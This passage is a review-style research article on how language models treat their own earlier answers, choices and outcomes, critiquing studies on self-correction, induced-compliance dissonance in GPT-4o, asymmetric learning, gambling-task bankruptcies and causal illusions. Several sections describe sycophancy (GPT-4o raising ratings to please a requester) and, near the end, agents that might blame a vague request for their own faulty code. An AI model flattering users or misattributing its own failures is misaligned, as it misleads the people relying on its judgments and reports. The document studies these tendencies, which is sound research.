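The results on stated authorship look contradictory. Kumaran and colleagues found that the bias disappeared when an answer was attributed to another model, and the word "your" had a large effect on GPT-4o's moral positions. But Khullar and colleagues found that telling models who had written an insecure patch barely changed their risk ratings.

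The prompts may be part of the explanation. Khullar and colleagues varied the statement while the patch was in the user turn, so the words "your action" had to make the model treat as its own a patch that the format presented as the user's. In the latitude test, the statement appears to have done the reverse, by telling the model that an answer it could "see above" wasn't its own, although the format presented it as such. It may be easier to get a model to disown text in the assistant turn than to claim text in the user turn.

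This doesn't cover the moral dilemmas, where a sentence alone was enough to shift GPT-4o's answers. The difference may be that "Your previous answer was 6" gives the model an answer to the question it has to answer, whereas "You wrote this patch" doesn't tell it whether the patch is safe, which it can settle by reading the code. A bare letter or number contains nothing else to assess, so its source may matter more.

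Ni's results fit this explanation. For questions that Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly only some of the time, Ni saved the model's first answer and reasoning, then replayed both before giving the advice. When the replayed answer was correct, it removed most of the effect of a wrong note with no argument and about half the effect of a false argument. This worked whether the text appeared in the model's earlier turn or in the user's message as another participant's solution. The replay gave the model a full argument, which can be useful whoever made it. Even so, the result counts against the view that models hold only to their own answers.

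None of this explains why moving a patch into the assistant turn shifts ratings so much, when the patch is just as readable there. Position may work through a separate mechanism. An experiment could test this by placing the same item in either the user or the assistant turn and telling the model that the item is its own, that it is another model's, or nothing about its source. The experiment would run every combination once with bare answers and once with full solutions, and would need to keep the accuracy information the same throughout.

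### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) varies where an error appears in the conversation, without stating who wrote it. Each test item contains an error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In one condition, the error is in the user's message, and the model replies to it. In the other, the error is at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there.

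Fourteen open models without reasoning training took the test on three sets of problems. The table shows how often they reached the right answer, including when Tsui added a single word after an error in the model's own reply:

| | Trivial questions | School mathematics, planted errors | Harder mathematics, errors from real model solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
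| Error in the model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Error in the reply, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the reply, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Error in the reply, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

The *self-correction blind spot* is the share of a model's ability to correct errors that disappears when the error is in its own reply. For school mathematics it is 1 − 18.3/88.1, or about 79%. The average over all models and problem sets was 64.5%, and adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 also had the blind spot. On the trivial questions, it was right 99.7% of the time when the user made the error and 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own reply.

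The models had the knowledge to correct these errors, since they could correct the same ones elsewhere. Tsui attributes the failure to training data that contain few examples of writers correcting themselves. In ordinary instruction data, at least half of the responses contain no word such as "wait" or "however", because people prefer polished answers to ones that include mistakes and corrections. Data generated by reasoning models contain dozens of such words per response. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of that kind reduced its blind spot by 76%, and reasoning models had little or no blind spot. If Tsui is right, a wish to be consistent isn't needed to explain the failure.

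The design also changes both whose text contains the error and whether the model starts a new reply. After an error in the user's message, the model begins a new reply, whereas an error in its own reply leaves it mid-answer, where it can simply stop. Tsui acknowledges that the two can't be separated here and limits the conclusion to conversational role, without claiming that authorship is the cause. Kumaran and colleagues' even-number task hints that starting a new reply matters a good deal. Gemma saw a wrong answer in its own earlier turn and, responding in a new turn, changed it three times out of four.

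Tsui found a direction in the internal activity of two small models that separates errors in the model's reply from errors in the user's message. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activity towards the "user's message" side raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while an equally large random shift raised it to 2.8% at most. So the role affects correction in that model. "Wait" hardly moved the activity in this direction, so it must work in some other way, perhaps by starting the kind of sentence that usually contains a correction.

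The 64.5% figure is for planted errors, many of them easy to spot. When models' own uncorrected mistakes were moved to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to catch some of the rest wherever the errors appeared. A developer who moves every answer into a new message for checking can expect a gain closer to this range than to 64.5%.

Adding "Wait" hints that something is wrong, so a model that gives up correct answers under the mildest contradiction might give them up here too. The benchmark can't measure this risk because every item in it contains an error. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a safeguard in which the agent writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's next message. The agent can then weigh an objection against this record, but the record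 could also make mistakes harder to correct. In Ni's test, a bare note naming the right option corrected 80% of Qwen3.5-27B's wrong answers when the model had no earlier reasoning in view, and 23% when it did.

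## Testing whether free choice changes a model's opinion

When a model sticks to an answer it chose, the reason could be the choice or just the presence of the answer in the transcript. Psychologists test whether choice matters in people with a procedure called *induced compliance*. A person writes an essay for one side of an issue, either under orders or by apparent choice, and then gives their own opinion. Suppose an opponent of public health insurance writes an essay supporting it. If an employer demanded the essay, the writer can explain it as part of the job. If the writer seems to have volunteered, the essay clashes with their opinion, and dissonance theory predicts that the opinion will move towards the essay. The human evidence for dissonance is contested, and *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) describes its own replication attempt as mostly failed.

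In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) used the procedure on GPT-4o, with essays about Vladimir Putin. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved further towards the essay's position when the prompt had offered a choice. The researchers had expected choice to make no difference to a machine.

### How the experiment worked

The main study had 900 conversations in late 2024, 150 in each of six conditions. GPT-4o wrote an essay of about 600 words in favor of Putin, against him, or, as a control, about the normal distribution in statistics. For each kind of essay, half of the prompts offered a choice and half gave an order.

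The choice prompt said that GPT-4o could "freely choose" whether to present Putin as a good or a bad leader, but added that the researchers already had a few essays of one kind and needed more of the other. The no-choice prompt said that GPT-4o "must" write the assigned essay and, in the pro-Putin version, ended with "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin."

The researchers then announced an unrelated task and told GPT-4o to give its "true perceptions" of Putin rather than base its answers on the essay. It rated him from 1 to 7 on four questions, each in a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer couldn't influence another. GPT-4o's ratings seemed to vary between accounts and from day to day, so the researchers ran one conversation from every condition on the same account and day before starting the next set.

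### How much choice added

The table shows how far each essay moved the combined ratings compared with the control essay. The unit is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of ratings within the groups.

| Essay | Under orders | With a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Putin | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Unfavourable to Putin | 1.37 | 1.83 |

By convention, a d of 0.8 is a large effect. It is misleading to compare these effects with those in research on people, as Lehr and colleagues do when they call theirs far larger. In a human study, the spread in ratings comes mostly from differences between people. Here every rating came from one model, which gives similar answers each time, so the spread is small and d can be large even if the ratings hardly move. In a pilot study about the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, GPT-4o gave a rating of exactly 5 after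 every freely chosen favourable essay and exactly 4 after every matching control essay. The researchers couldn't calculate d because that requires dividing by the spread, which was zero.

The original seven-point scale gives a better idea of the size. The next table shows how much higher GPT-4o rated Putin after a favourable essay than after an unfavourable one:

| Question | Gap under orders | Gap with a choice |
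|---|---|---|
| How good a leader is he overall? | 0.98 | 1.46 |
| Is he good or bad for Russia? | 1.53 | 2.08 |
| How effective are his economic policies? | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| Is he visionary or short-sighted? | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Free choice widened the gap by about half a point on the first two questions, less on the third and almost nothing on the fourth. Most of each gap appeared without free choice, even though GPT-4o had been told to ignore the essay. After a model has argued one side of a subject, it is therefore better to ask for its assessment in a new conversation, whether or not it chose the side.

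The evidence for choice is also uneven. Ratings were clearly higher with a choice than under orders after favourable essays (d = 0.98), but only slightly lower after unfavourable ones (d = 0.25). This second difference was significant for the combined score but not for GPT-4o's numeric ratings alone (p = 0.07). The combined score averages GPT-4o's verbal and numeric ratings. The researchers decided to use it after finding that the two sometimes differed, which they had not foreseen. For example, a response might describe Putin as "slightly to somewhat bad", which is 2.5 on the scale, but rate him 3.5.

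Lehr and colleagues argue that the small difference understates the effect of choice, because the choice prompts raised ratings of Putin a little whatever the essay was about. Choice lowered the average rating after unfavourable essays by 0.17 standard deviations of all the ratings, and raised it after control essays by 0.10. Relative to the control, choice therefore added 0.27 to the effect of an unfavourable essay, about the same as the 0.29 it added for a favourable one. This correction is reasonable, but the rise after control essays makes up more than a third of the 0.27 and is small enough to be due to chance.

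### Were the chosen essays better?

GPT-4o wrote a new essay in every conversation, so its ratings may have moved further when it had a choice only because those essays were more persuasive.

To check, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin. Two questions measured how positive the essay and its author were towards him, one measured clarity, and one measured how satisfying the argument would be to a reader who already agreed. The last question replaced a direct one about persuasiveness, because Claude had consistently refused to call favourable essays persuasive.

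Favourable essays were slightly more positive when the model had a choice (6.41 out of 7, against 6.28), and unfavourable ones were slightly less negative. Choice widened the gap by 0.56 standard deviations, or 0.53 after adjusting for all four ratings, so essay quality as Claude measured it explains very little of the effect. However, nearly every essay scored close to 7 for clarity, which leaves little room to detect a difference, and two essays with the same scores can use different arguments. A stricter test would be to paste the essays from one condition into conversations that begin with the other prompt.

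### The dispute over context

A language model's *context window* is the text it can take into account when it produces the next word. Praise of Putin in that text could make further praise more likely, regardless of why it is there. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may explain why the model's opinion shifts when it is ordered to write the essay. They argue that it can't explain the extra shift when the model is given a choice, because the essay is in the context window either way.

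In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) argue that the words offering a choice are part of the context, like everything else in the prompt, and that models often respond strongly to arbitrary changes of wording. They conclude that an effect of those words is not evidence of anything like a self.

They also repeated an earlier, smaller study by Lehr and colleagues, in which every prompt offered a choice. In some conversations GPT-4o wrote the essay, and in others the user's message supplied it. They ran the study in the ChatGPT interface, then through OpenAI's API, and finally with the whole exchange in a single block of text that labelled the essay as the model's or the user's. In all three versions, GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved in the essay's direction, whoever had written it.

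This is good evidence that a model doesn't need to write an essay to be swayed by it. But Cummins and colleagues varied who wrote the essay and which side it took, not whether the model had a choice, so they didn't test the disputed effect. Their conclusion that the model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's is also too strong, because an essay could sway the model in both cases but more in one. Khullar and colleagues found that moving a patch into the assistant turn changed a model's verdict, so at least some models treat text in the assistant turn differently from text in the user turn.

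In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also present new data that they say invalidate the evidence in Cummins et al.'s letter. In *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, a Harvard article about the original study, Lehr agrees that positive text about Putin should lead to more positive text, but says this doesn't explain why the effect was much larger when the model had a choice.

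One side is right that the essay's presence is enough to shift the ratings, and the other is right that its presence doesn't explain why the shift depends on the prompt. But something in the prompt other than choice could explain that dependence.

### What else differed between the prompts

The order is more forceful than the offer of a choice and gives no reason for wanting that kind of essay. Its final request mentions only one side, while the choice prompt's request is for a case that Putin is "either a good or a bad leader". Any of these differences could affect the later ratings.

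One pilot study tested a milder alternative to the order, in which the prompt told GPT-4o that it had been randomly assigned to one side, without insisting. Choice widened the gap between favourable and unfavourable essays by 0.91 standard deviations compared with the order, but by 0.52 compared with random assignment. With about 20 conversations per condition, the difference between these figures could be due to chance. If it is real, a good part of the apparent effect of choice comes from the force of the order.

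In some copies of these conversations, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether it had chosen freely. It often said that it had no choice, even when the prompt had offered one. Lehr and colleagues note that this denial should weaken the effect. Yet choice still widened the gap, by 0.94 compared with the order and 0.71 compared with random assignment. This casts some doubt on the idea that GPT-4o's ratings moved because it believed it had written the essay freely.

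The instruction to ignore the essay may matter as well. In a pilot without it, choice widened the gap by 0.26, which was not significant, compared with 0.87 in a similar pilot with it. The researchers' explanation is that a demand for praise makes the requester look like an admirer of Putin, so GPT-4o gave higher ratings to please them, and the request for its "true perceptions" reduced this sycophancy. But the instruction could also be easier to follow after an order, because an essay written under orders is plainly not a statement of the writer's views and is therefore easier to set aside than one the writer chose.

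### Other leaders and other models

The preprint's supplement includes small pilots on GPT-4o with essays on Xi Jinping and El-Sisi. Their results are mixed, although Harvard reports that replications with essays on these leaders confirmed the original finding. In the first Xi pilot, with 20 conversations per condition, choice had no significant effect. Choice did have a significant effect in the second Xi pilot, for which the researchers added a question asking GPT-4o to agree that it had, or had not, freely chosen to write a "highly positive" or negative essay. With El-Sisi and the same added question, choice strengthened the effect of favourable essays only.

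In most of the 12 pilots, choice appeared to strengthen the effect. Two pilots used a question about Putin's leadership style, and neither gave clear evidence that choice mattered. The main study didn't include that question, but the researchers registered its design before collecting the data and published the unsuccessful pilots, so readers can see how much the result depends on the question.

As of early December 2026, no other team appears to have published a direct replication of the choice effect, on GPT-4o or any other model. Kundu and Goswami (2025) tested several models for "cognitive dissonance" in *AI Through the Human Lens*, but they report self-contradiction, which can occur without any choice.

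The closest test on another model comes from *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), in which Gemma 2 9B played participants in simulated versions of classic experiments. In one, a character spends half an hour turning pegs, then accepts either $5 or $200 to tell the next participant that the task was enjoyable. Dissonance theory predicts that the smaller payment will make the character like the task more, because $5 is too little to justify the lie.

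People in the original 1959 study rated the task at 1.35 after the small payment and −0.05 after the large one, on a scale from −5 to 5. Gemma's characters rated it at 1.15 and 1.33, a difference in the opposite direction that could easily be chance. Characters who had only agreed to describe the task rated it at 0.40. Those who had agreed to praise it gave higher ratings whatever the payment, as the context explanation would predict.

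Matyas and colleagues reproduced the human pattern when they added reasoning steps based on dissonance theory, such as looking for conflicts between a character's attitudes and actions. But they kept adjusting the simulations until the pattern appeared, so this only shows that a model can act out the theory when instructed to. The result for plain Gemma doesn't refute Lehr and colleagues either, because Gemma is a much weaker model than GPT-4o, the experiment varied payment rather than choice, and the opinions belonged to fictional characters.

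### Does the effect show a self?

Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has "some functional analog to the human sense of self". They mean something that affects behaviour as a self would, without implying consciousness or free will. They argue that choice can matter only if there is an agent, at least as a point of reference, to whom the choice belongs.

Some of the results do look like dissonance. After the control essay, GPT-4o rated Putin as somewhat bad for Russia, and choice strengthened only the favourable essay's effect on that rating. The model rated his economic policies as slightly effective, and on that question choice strengthened only the unfavourable essay's effect. In both cases, choice strengthened the effect of the essay that opposed the model's starting view, as the theory predicts. But GPT-4o also started with a positive view of Putin as a visionary, and choice didn't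 strengthen the unfavourable essay's effect on that question. Ratings that were already low may also have had less room to fall.

Even a perfect match with human behaviour wouldn't show that a model has a self, because a simpler process could produce the same result. People who volunteer to praise a politician usually like that politician more than people who praise him under orders. A model trained on human writing could have learned this pattern. It would then predict a higher rating of Putin from an assistant that chose to praise him than from one that was told to, just as it would for any other writer.

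An experiment could separate these explanations by showing GPT-4o the same prompts and essays as part of another writer's conversation, then asking it to predict that writer's ratings and give its own. If the writer's free choice raises only the predicted ratings, GPT-4o uses the choice to predict the writer's opinion without changing its own. If the choice also raises GPT-4o's own ratings by as much as when GPT-4o chose, the effect doesn't depend on who chose, and the argument for a self fails. The argument would gain support if GPT-4o's own ratings changed with choice only when GPT-4o made the choice.

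## Testing how a model learns from outcomes it controls

Choosing something can also affect what a model learns from the result. An agent that trades shares, for example, sees a profit or a loss after each decision and must decide how much to change its strategy. If it learns more from profits than from losses, it will come to overrate the strategies it has chosen, even if it judged every option fairly at the start.

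*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) reports the first direct test of whether a language model learns differently from good and bad results, and whether this depends on who made the choice. It tested only Claude v1.3, which is now very old. The model seemed to learn more from good results than from bad ones after its own choices, but equally from both after someone else's.

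### The slot-machine experiment

In the first experiment, the model visits four imaginary casinos 24 times each. Every casino has two slot machines, and each machine pays either $0.50 or nothing. Some machines pay out 25% of the time and others 75%, and the model has to learn which are which by playing. Before each choice, the prompt lists all earlier results in lines such as "Machine B in Casino 4 delivered 0.5 dollars", and the model then picks the next machine. The model's weights never change, so it can learn only from this list. The prompt introduces the list as what "you" have received, so the experiment tests stated authorship.

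To describe the learning, the researchers used the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a formula that psychologists have relied on since 1972. The learner keeps an estimate of what each machine pays and updates it after every play:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the surprise, which is positive when the result is better than expected and negative when it is worse. With a learning rate of 0 the estimate never changes, and with a rate of 1 the latest result replaces it. Schubert and colleagues allowed separate rates for positive and negative surprises. A second formula turns the estimates into choices, so that the learner usually picks the machine with the higher estimate but sometimes picks the other. The researchers then searched for the learning rates that best reproduced the model's choices.

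The best-fitting rates averaged 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. Suppose a learner starts with an estimate of $0.25, wins $0.50 and then wins nothing. The table compares the fitted rates with an equal rate of 0.35 for both kinds of surprise, which is only an illustration:

| Learning rates | Start | After the win | After the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 for good surprises, 0.10 for bad | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
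| 0.35 for both | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

In the first row, the win raises the estimate by 0.87 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.22, and the loss lowers it by only 0.10 × 0.47 = 0.05. The final estimate is $0.42, although the two plays paid $0.25 on average.

More experience would not correct this error. If the learner kept playing a machine that wins 25% of the time and pays $0.125 on average, its estimate would hover around $0.37. For a machine that wins 75% of the time and pays $0.375 on average, the estimate would hover around $0.48. The better machine still has the higher estimate, so the learner can choose fairly well while overrating every machine it plays. Claude improved with practice, about as much as people had in the original version of the task.

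### Unchosen machines and other players

In the second experiment, the model also saw what the other machine would have paid. It again learned more from better-than-expected payouts on the machine it had chosen, but for the unchosen machine it learned more from worse-than-expected ones. Both patterns favour the choice it had just made, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. A formula with two learning rates, one for results that supported the choice and one for results that counted against it, described the model's behaviour better than a formula with four.

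The third experiment introduced another player. In some blocks, half of the results came from visits on which "someone else played" and the rest from the model's own choices. The model's fitted learning rates after its own plays were 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. For the other player's results, a single rate was enough to fit both kinds of surprise.

That last finding is less certain than the asymmetry for the model's own plays. Schubert and colleagues used a criterion that penalises extra rates to compare a formula with one rate for the other player's results against a formula with two. By that criterion, the one-rate formula had, on average, a 77% probability of being the better one, so a small asymmetry could have gone undetected.

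The comparison also changes both who chose the machine and whether the model had a stake in the result. The prompt told the model to maximise the points from its own visits, and the other player's winnings did not count towards that total. The model might therefore have learned differently from its own plays because it had chosen the machine, or because the points were its own.

Two extra conditions would separate these explanations. In one, another player would choose the machine and the model would keep the points. In the other, the model would choose and the other player would keep the points. The asymmetry should appear only when the model chooses if it depends on control, and only when the model keeps the points if it depends on benefit.

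The results also differed, because the other player tried both machines equally often, whereas the model could concentrate on the one it preferred. The wording changed as well, since the model "earned" its points and the other player "received" them. A fixed-item test would avoid these problems by using one list of results and changing only the name of the player.

### Biased learning or a habit of repeating

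Schubert and colleagues inferred the learning rates from Claude's choices and did not ask how much reward it expected from each machine. A learner can make the same choices for other reasons.

Godara (2025) demonstrated this in *Bias or Optimality?* with a simulated learner that has no bias. The learner uses Bayes' rule to estimate each machine's chance of winning. Its estimate is 1/2 before any plays, 2/3 after one win, and 1/2 again after one win and one loss. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, this is equivalent to the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 1/3 for the first result, 1/4 for the second, 1/5 for the third and so on. The rate is the same for wins and losses, but it falls with each result because a new result matters less when the learner has already seen many.

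Godara then analysed this learner's choices with the standard method, which assumes that learning rates stay constant. The unbiased learner appeared to have the same two biases that Schubert and colleagues found in Claude, learning more from good news about the chosen machine and from bad news about the other one. This happens because a learner with falling rates gradually stops switching between machines. Equal, constant rates can't reproduce so little switching, but a bias towards the chosen machine can, so the biased formula fits the choices best.

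The same doubt applies to research on people. Godara reanalysed an earlier human experiment and found that, after a penalty for complexity, the unbiased learner described most participants better than the biased formulas. Godara doesn't conclude that people are unbiased, because the result depends on the penalty and people may combine some bias with falling learning rates.

Godara notes, citing previous work, that a habit of repeating earlier choices can also look like biased learning. Language models seem to have this habit. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model two options that produced rewards equally often. People had divided their choices almost evenly in this task. The models nearly always began with the option called X, and an early win made them likely to stay with it. This didn't reduce their expected rewards,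 because the options were equally good.

A habit of repeating choices could explain the result with the other player. A model can repeat only its own choices, so the habit would make it look biased about its own plays but not about someone else's. Claude could therefore have produced the pattern that Schubert and colleagues found even if it learned from both players' results in the same way.

Godara proposes a test that could distinguish biased estimates from unbiased ones. At the end of the task, the learner learns the payout of a new machine, which pays less than a biased learner would expect from one of the old machines but more than an unbiased learner would expect from it. Given a choice between the two, a biased learner should prefer the old machine and an unbiased learner the new one. With a language model, an experimenter can also ask for the estimates directly, in a separate copy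 of the conversation.

### The argument that the asymmetry is rational

Schubert and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may be a good strategy rather than a mistake. They trained small neural networks from scratch to win as many points as possible on slot machines with random odds. Earlier research suggests that such training produces nearly optimal players. These networks won more than either Claude or people, and they showed all three patterns: optimism about chosen machines, pessimism about unchosen ones, and equal learning from good and bad results they had not controlled.

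Reacting weakly to losses could plausibly help, because it keeps the player on a good slot machine after a loss. Even a good machine sometimes pays nothing, and a player who leaves it each time will waste plays on a worse one.

The networks also show that the pattern does not require a human-like self-image. They were trained without language or any text about people, and learned only which behaviour earned points. Their input was numerical and included a code for whether a choice was free or forced.

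But Godara's result weakens the argument, because the standard method finds a false asymmetry in the unbiased Bayesian learner, and a nearly optimal player should behave much like that learner. The networks' estimates may therefore have been accurate. Godara makes a similar point about earlier simulations in which biased learners earned more than unbiased ones. The unbiased learners had constant learning rates, so a bias may have helped only by making up for the lack of a falling rate. The fact that it can be sensible to stay with a machine that has done well therefore doesn't justify overrating it.

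The argument also applies only to tasks like these, in which the odds stay the same. If a good machine gradually got worse, a player that reacted weakly to losses would be slow to leave it. Schubert and colleagues do not establish whether a language model would keep the asymmetry in tasks where it lowers the score.

### Choice and the odds of success

Learning too much from wins is different from an illusion of control, in which someone overestimates their influence on chance outcomes. A strict test of the illusion would use an outcome that depends only on chance, vary whether the model appears to control it, and ask the model how likely success is. No published test of a language model appears to do all three.

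Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, came closest to testing this. They tested 20 models for 30 biases, using decisions a manager might face. In the test for the illusion of control, they told the model that an activity succeeds 50% of the time and asked it to estimate its own chance of success. They also added a feature that can encourage the illusion in people, such as a choice, a competitor, familiarity with the task or personal involvement. GPT-4o scored 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Raising an estimate from 50% to nearly 60% would give about that score.

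This test varies apparent control, but the outcome is not pure chance. A manager who knows a task well and takes part in it may succeed more often than average, so GPT-4o's higher estimate could be a reasonable use of the extra information. Asking the same question about a lottery ticket would be a better test.

### Models that set their own bets

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) varied how much control models had over their bets. Six models each started with $100 and played a slot machine that won 30% of the time and paid three times the bet. They lost an average of $0.10 per dollar bet (0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10), so the best decision was to stop at once. In some games every bet was $10, and in others the model could bet between $5 and $100. The models went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of games with fixed bets, compared with 5% to 72% when they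 set their own bets.

Larger bets cause more bankruptcies regardless of who chooses them, so the researchers ran a second comparison with three models and the same maximum bet in both conditions. In one condition the models had to bet the maximum every time, and in the other they could bet any amount up to it. The models still went bankrupt more often when they could choose, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum, even though their average bets were smaller.

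Part of this gap arose because models often declined to play when the fixed bet was large. GPT-4o-mini played 36% of games when the bet was fixed at $70, but all of them when it could choose a bet up to $70. Refusal can't explain the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played every game in both of these conditions. It went bankrupt in 20% of games with the fixed bet and 62% when it chose the bet.

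A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B added one freedom at a time:

| Who sets the bet | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The experimenter sets it at $70 | 2% |
| The model picks it once, up to $70 | 5% |
| The model picks it again each round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model picks it again each round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

Picking a bet once, which is the closest of these to picking a lottery ticket, made almost no difference. The large increase came when the model could change its bet after a loss. Lee and colleagues attribute this to loss chasing, which means betting more to win back losses. Another reason is that being able to change the bet lets a player keep playing. A player who has lost $70 out of $100 can't place the same bet again but can place smaller ones if the rules allow it, and anyone who plays a losing game for long enough will probably run out of money.

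In a separate investment game, asking models to set their own profit target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. Telling them to maximise their reward had no such effect. But the researchers didn't assign the same target to other models, so having a target could have caused the increase, whoever chose it.

Lee and colleagues looked for an illusion of control, meaning a belief that one can influence the slot machine, by searching the models' explanations for phrases such as "my strategy" or "carefully chosen". Prompts that asked for a profit target led to more language typical of gamblers, including these phrases. But a player can have a strategy for choosing bets without believing that it changes the odds, and no human readers checked whether the keywords picked out the right passages. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a clearer example when it noted that two $5 bets had won and two $10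 bets had lost, and suggested that smaller bets might help.

The experiments vary the model's control over the size of its bet, which affects how much money it ends up with. They don't vary control over whether the machine pays out, and the published prompts never ask the model for its chance of winning. Misjudged odds don't seem to be the main cause of the bankruptcies. Among prompts with the same number of added instructions, those that stated both the 30% chance and the payout had bankruptcy rates only 5 to 8 percentage points lower than the others.

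### Seeing causes where there are none

An illusion of control is a kind of causal illusion, which means seeing a causal link that the evidence doesn't support. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested for causal illusions in general with 1,000 medical scenarios. Each scenario listed 20 to 100 patients and showed which had received a treatment and which had recovered. Recovery was equally common with and without the treatment. In one example, 40 of 100 treated patients recovered, and so did 40 of 100 untreated ones.

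The models rated each treatment's effectiveness from 0 (it didn't work) to 100 (it worked completely). The correct answer was 0, but the average rating was 76 for GPT-4o-mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o-mini never answered 0. Some treatments were real drugs, such as paracetamol for fever, which a model has good reason to rate higher. However, the ratings were no lower for invented drugs. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have avoided the ends of the scale.

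This experiment doesn't vary control. The model plays a doctor or a researcher who reads records, and it never decides who gets the treatment. Experimenters could easily adapt it to test ownership by telling the model in one version of the prompt that it had prescribed the drug to these patients, and in another that a colleague had. If the records were the same in both, a higher rating in the first version would be an ownership effect.

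*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5.2, with about 100 people on each of three tasks. In one, the prompt described 26 actions by members of one animal community and 13 by members of another, with the same proportion of good actions in both. The models chose a teammate from the community with fewer described actions 15% of the time on average, and people did so 46% of the time. In another task, models and people rated how likely it was that two events were connected, such as a burst of emails between a boss and a coworker followed by a refused promotion. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant "uncertain", the models averaged 5.4 and people 4.3.

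The first result may not be an illusion. With 18 good actions out of 26 in one community and 9 out of 13 in the other, a Bayesian learner with no initial opinion would expect 67.9% of future actions to be good in the first and 66.7% in the second. The larger amount of evidence justifies a very slight preference for the first community, which is enough for a consistent chooser to pick it every time. A follow-up gives more convincing evidence of an illusion, because four models still usually chose the larger set of actions in seven of eight tests when it had a lower proportion of good ones.

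Mai and colleagues adapted their tasks from research by Whitson and Galinsky (2008), who found that people see more illusory patterns when they lack control. The new study also tests for illusory patterns, but it doesn't vary control or who is affected. The promotion scenario is always about "you", so the study can't show whether a model would see a weaker connection if someone else had been refused the promotion.

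### Who faces the outcome

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) varies who faces the outcome. In the main test, Cho and Koshiyama ask 16 models for the chance that something will succeed and, in a separate prompt, the chance that it will fail. The two answers should add up to 100%. They call the number of points by which the total exceeds 100 the skew, and describe a positive skew as optimism. Fourteen models had a positive skew, between 4.2 and 16.6 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a negative skew.

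In a smaller check, the researchers tested whether sycophancy explained the optimism by describing the same situation as one that "a person", "you" or "your friend" was considering. Changing the wording made a difference of less than 2 points in each of the two models they tested, so they ruled this explanation out.

The null result is weaker than it looks, because skew doesn't measure optimism well. Skew is the sum of the two estimates minus 100. A model that puts both success and failure at 60% has a skew of 20 and counts as optimistic, while a model that puts success at 80% and failure at 20% has a skew of 0. If changing "a person" to "you" raised a model's estimate of success from 50% to 60% and lowered its estimate of failure from 50% to 40%, the model would be more optimistic, but its skew would still be 0. If the 2-point figure refers to skew, the check could have missed this effect.

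It is also unclear whom the models took "you" to mean. The researchers' argument holds only if it means the user, whom a model might want to please. But the prompt addresses the model, so "You are considering..." puts the model in the position of the person facing the outcome. On that reading, the check tested whether assigning the model this role changes its judgments, and it showed little or no effect. A prompt that began "I am considering..." would clearly refer to the user. None of these wordings changes how much control the model has, because it makes no decision in any of them.

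When a scenario in the benchmark stated the odds, every model repeated them exactly. A model told that a lottery ticket has a 1% chance of winning will therefore probably answer 1%, whether or not it picked the ticket. A more revealing test of the illusion of control would leave the odds out and have the model estimate them from a list of past results. The same list would be attributed to the model's own picks in one version and to someone else's in the other.

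## Testing how responsibility affects blame and further investment

When a coding agent's patch takes a website down, someone has to work out what went wrong and decide whether to keep repairing the patch or abandon it. If the same agent does this, it is judging a failure it is responsible for. It might show the actor-observer asymmetry by blaming a vague request when the fault lies in its own code. Or it might escalate its commitment by spending another day on a design it should drop.

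Models shift blame in some tests, but there is much weaker evidence that they invest further because they made the original decision. The most direct recent tests show either no effect or a small effect in the opposite direction.

### The same failure as actor and as auditor

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, had GPT-5.1 write 200 short records of failed tasks. (This is a different team from the one that asked models who had written a message.) In half of them, a person gives an agent a task, and in the other half, one agent makes a plan and another carries it out. The records cover ten fields, from coding to translation. The researchers told GPT-5.1 to leave the cause open, so that either side could be at fault.

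In one record, an agent asks another to "clean up the code" in a file with dead imports and unused functions. The second agent removes 12 lines and reports that it has finished, but no tests are updated. The request was vague about what to preserve, but the second agent could have asked.

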